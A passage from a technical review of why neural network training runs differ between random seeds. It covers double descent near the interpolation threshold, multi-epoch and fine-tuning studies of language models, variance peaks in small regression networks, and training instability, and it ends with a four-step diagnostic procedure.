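where R is the number of passes and n the number of unique tokens. Four passes through a billion tokens give z = 0.3 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.9 for one with 300 million, so the extra loss is about three times as large. With the unique data held fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is what the threshold account would lead one to expect, since a larger model fits the same data in fewer passes. A second pass cost almost nothing at any of the budgets they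 tried.

Kim and colleagues went further and trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million unique tokens, so the larger models had more parameters than tokens. Too many passes over the data raised the test loss. With standard settings, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after they tuned the number of passes for each size. Once they also tuned the weight decay, loss fell steadily with size, though the largest models needed about 30 times the usual value. They note that this agrees with double descent theory, in which an optimal penalty removes the peak.

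They estimate that the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as more models are added, while the loss of a single model would approach 3.43 as it is enlarged. Training each member for more passes with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27, although these settings were worse for a single model. They apparently added errors that differed between seeds, and averaging removed those errors.

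Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, measured how this removable error grows during training. They trained two sets of 20 models with 85 million parameters each, all on the same 20 million tokens. The models in one set differed only in initialization, and those in the other also differed in data order. Within each set, they compared the losses of ensembles of different sizes at many points in training. At each point, the loss of an average of K models was close to

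L∞ + α / K

where L∞ is the estimated loss of an infinite ensemble and α is the part that averaging removes. The value of α hardly changed over the first 1,000 steps, or about six and a half passes through the data. By the fortieth pass it had grown about tenfold. The 1/K pattern held in both sets. Averaging also moved the best stopping point to a later pass, because more of the late growth in error canceled.

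Yang, Miao and Bordelon explain the growth with a random-feature model trained repeatedly on the same noiseless examples. At p = n, the variance across random features grows as the square root of training time, while the error that all seeds share stays bounded. At any other fixed ratio of p to n, the variance eventually stops growing. Li and Goldenfeld found the same square-root rate for test error in linear regression at the threshold, but here the growing part is seed variance.

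This is the best evidence that the threshold mechanism affects language models, but it is indirect. Nobody knows which transformer corresponds to p = n. Each of a language model's predictions covers about 50,000 possible tokens, so the estimated threshold changes by a factor of about 50,000 depending on whether we count one equation per prediction or one per possible token. No second descent accompanied the growth of α, and ordinary overfitting could produce a similar rise.

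### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can reach interpolation easily. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked solutions to reasoning problems. They kept the number of updates at 51,200, so a run with more passes used fewer distinct examples. The scores below average three benchmarks in mathematics and science:

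| Passes | Distinct examples | Training tokens predicted correctly (Olmo3-7B) | Score, Olmo3-7B | Score, Qwen3-8B | Score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Benchmark scores were close to their best where the training error first reached zero, which is where the double descent curve would predict the worst scores. Part of the reason is that the benchmarks measure something other than accurate prediction of each token. The Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Meanwhile, loss on held-out solutions kept rising. The two Qwen models' decline at high pass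 counts may come from the shrinking number of distinct examples as well as from overfitting. The threshold could therefore explain seed variation in a fine-tuned model that interpolates its training data, but interpolation alone is not enough to predict a poor score or large differences between seeds.

### Variance peaks in small regression networks

The hardest case to classify comes from much smaller networks. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to predict a mean and a variance for each input. They used six regression datasets and nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, with 50 repetitions at each size. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed value, so lower scores are better.

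On three real datasets, the score varied most at an intermediate training size. The worst case was a dataset on bicycle rentals in Seoul. With 100 training examples, only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of the average score, or about three of the 50. Zhan and colleagues put the typical relative error of a single run at 93.6%, although the mean and standard deviation they list for the same setting imply about 51%. The table gives means and standard deviations for single networks and for ensembles of five:

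| Dataset | Training examples | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Bike | 10 | 0.84 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
| Seoul Bike | 100 | 0.95 ± 0.48 | 1.11 ± 0.56 |
| Seoul Bike | 500 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 100 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 0.03 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 500 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.53 ± 0.15 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 1,000 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
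| Tetouan (electricity use) | 10 | 1.12 ± 0.42 | 1.09 ± 0.59 |
| Tetouan (electricity use) | 20 | 1.30 ± 1.03 | 1.24 ± 1.01 |
| Tetouan (electricity use) | 500 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |

This looks like double descent in the number of examples. More data made the average score worse before making it much better, and the spread between runs grew as the score worsened and shrank as it improved. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the intermediate sizes may lie in the sensitive range near the interpolation threshold. MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop, which average over random changes to the network or its weights, mostly showed no such peak. This also fits their explanation, since both methods regularize the network.

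The positions of the peaks are harder to reconcile with a threshold. Single runs were least reliable at 100, 500 and 20 examples, all far below the network's parameter count, which is about 4,900 on the Seoul and robot-arm data and slightly lower on the electricity data. Effective model complexity depends on the data and the training procedure, so the threshold could differ between datasets, but a plot of training error against n would be needed to show that the threshold lies at these sizes.

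Zhan and colleagues have more direct evidence for another cause, the loss function. The network minimizes

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance. The force that corrects the mean is (y − μ)/σ². If the prediction is off by 2 and the predicted variance is 1, the force is 2. If the network instead predicts a variance of 100, the force is only 0.02. A network can therefore respond to a bad prediction by raising its variance, which slows any later correction of the mean.

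They tested this by training with β-NLL, a modified loss in which the force shrinks with σ instead of σ². In the example, the force would be 0.2. The variance of the score then fell steadily with n on all three datasets. They also tried other remedies on the robot-arm data. The curve stayed irregular when they trained four times as long, and when they trained ten networks and kept the one with the best validation score. There were also no peaks on four classification datasets, where the networks don't predict a variance.

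The change of loss is strong evidence because the network and the training sizes stayed the same. It does not rule out the threshold as an explanation, since a different loss can also change how closely a network fits its data by the end of training. Zhan and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the two contributions, and both may contribute.

The peaks also do not show that the seed is responsible. Each repetition drew a new training set as well as a new initialization, so the spread includes sampling variance. The ensembles roughly indicate which matters more, because the five members of each share a training set. If the networks' scores varied independently and the ensemble's score were close to their average, its standard deviation would be √5, or about 2.2, times smaller than a single network's. On the robot-arm data the spread fell by a factor of 2.3, from 0.34 to 0.15,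 which suggests that the seed matters a lot there. On the Seoul data it rose from 0.48 to 0.56, and on the electricity data it hardly changed, so most of the variation in those two cases seems to be common to all networks trained on the same examples. In the random-feature model, by contrast, averaging over seeds shrinks the terms that cause the peak.

### How much language models vary between seeds

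For language models trained in a single pass, the average loss varies very little between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested combinations of five design changes in small models that used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats across repeated runs, while the most useful change lowered it by about 0.098 nats. Before repeating any runs, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the spread of the measured effects and got about 0.020 nats, nearly six times the standard deviation measured later. The seed changed both the initial weights and the portion of the corpus used for training, so even the smaller figure includes variation from the data as well as from initialization.

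A stable average can hide large differences in individual predictions, as in Jordan's image networks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Every run used about 300 billion tokens, which is more than 700 per parameter even for the largest models. Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss had spiked during training.

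Runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, this means that two runs choose the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Agreement had been higher early in training, with κ at about 0.7, before the models became more accurate. These models were far from interpolation, so the threshold cannot explain their disagreement.

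Benchmark scores after fine-tuning can vary far more between seeds than pretraining loss does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek benchmark. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7.

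Each run made only one pass through about 59,000 examples, so interpolation is an unlikely cause. The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and it did much worse on logic problems. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labeled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. A small shift in the relative probabilities the model gives to two answers can change many answers at once when the questions are similar. The length and language of the model's written reasoning barely changed between seeds.

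Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that detecting their largest recipe effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe. They advise running the seed comparison before testing changes to the recipe.

### Runs that diverge after a change in one bit

Seeds matter far from the threshold partly because training is unstable. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained pairs of networks with identical settings and changed one first-layer weight in one network by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, about one part in ten million. The trained networks still differed substantially in accuracy and loss.

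This is possible because the difference between two runs compounds during training. If it doubled every 100 steps, for example, it would grow ten-million-fold in about 2,300 steps. Summers and Dinneen use this instability to explain why initialization, data order and other sources of randomness all produce similar amounts of variation. A slight change to the weights from any of these sources is enough, because training amplifies it. Altıntaş and colleagues showed that the separated runs can end in different minima of the loss.

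*Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) treats such unpredictability as intrinsic to training. In a riddled basin, starting points that lead to one outcome lie arbitrarily close to points that lead to another. If training has this structure, controlling the starting weights more precisely cannot guarantee the same result.

Instability explains why two nearly identical runs separate, but it does not determine how much their final predictions differ. Random-feature models lack this instability, yet their seed variance still peaks at p = n. In an ordinary deep network, changing one bit can be enough to produce the usual amount of disagreement, and the network's distance from the threshold is one factor that may affect this amount.

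### A diagnostic procedure

Someone who finds large differences between runs can test the threshold explanation in four steps:

1. **Plot the training error.** Record the final training error at each model size or data size, and record it separately for any subset that the training data repeat. If it stays far from zero everywhere, interpolation is not the cause. In a language model, compare the loss on text from the training set with the loss on new text.

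2. **Sweep the width or the amount of data.** Use small steps around the point where the training error approaches zero, and keep the rest of the training procedure the same. The threshold explanation requires a peak near this point, and the peak should move to larger networks when the amount of data or label noise increases. Disagreement that is about equally large at every size has another cause.

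3. **Repeat the seeds on fixed data.** Train about ten networks at each size on exactly the same examples and save their full outputs on the same test inputs. Compute the variance of these outputs as well as the spread of the scores. Then keep the seed fixed and redraw the data. For the Seoul networks, ten seeds on one set of 100 examples, followed by one seed on ten such sets, would show how much of the spread needs a new training set. Repeating the first comparison on a few other sets would guard against an untypical one.

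4. **Add regularization or averaging.** Average the outputs of networks trained on the same data. A peak that survives averaging over many seeds probably comes from something the networks share, such as the training examples or the loss function. Stronger weight decay is a less specific test, since it can also remove a peak that comes from the data alone. If the peak resists both, changing the loss while keeping the network and data fixed, as Zhan and colleagues did, tests whether the training objective is responsible.
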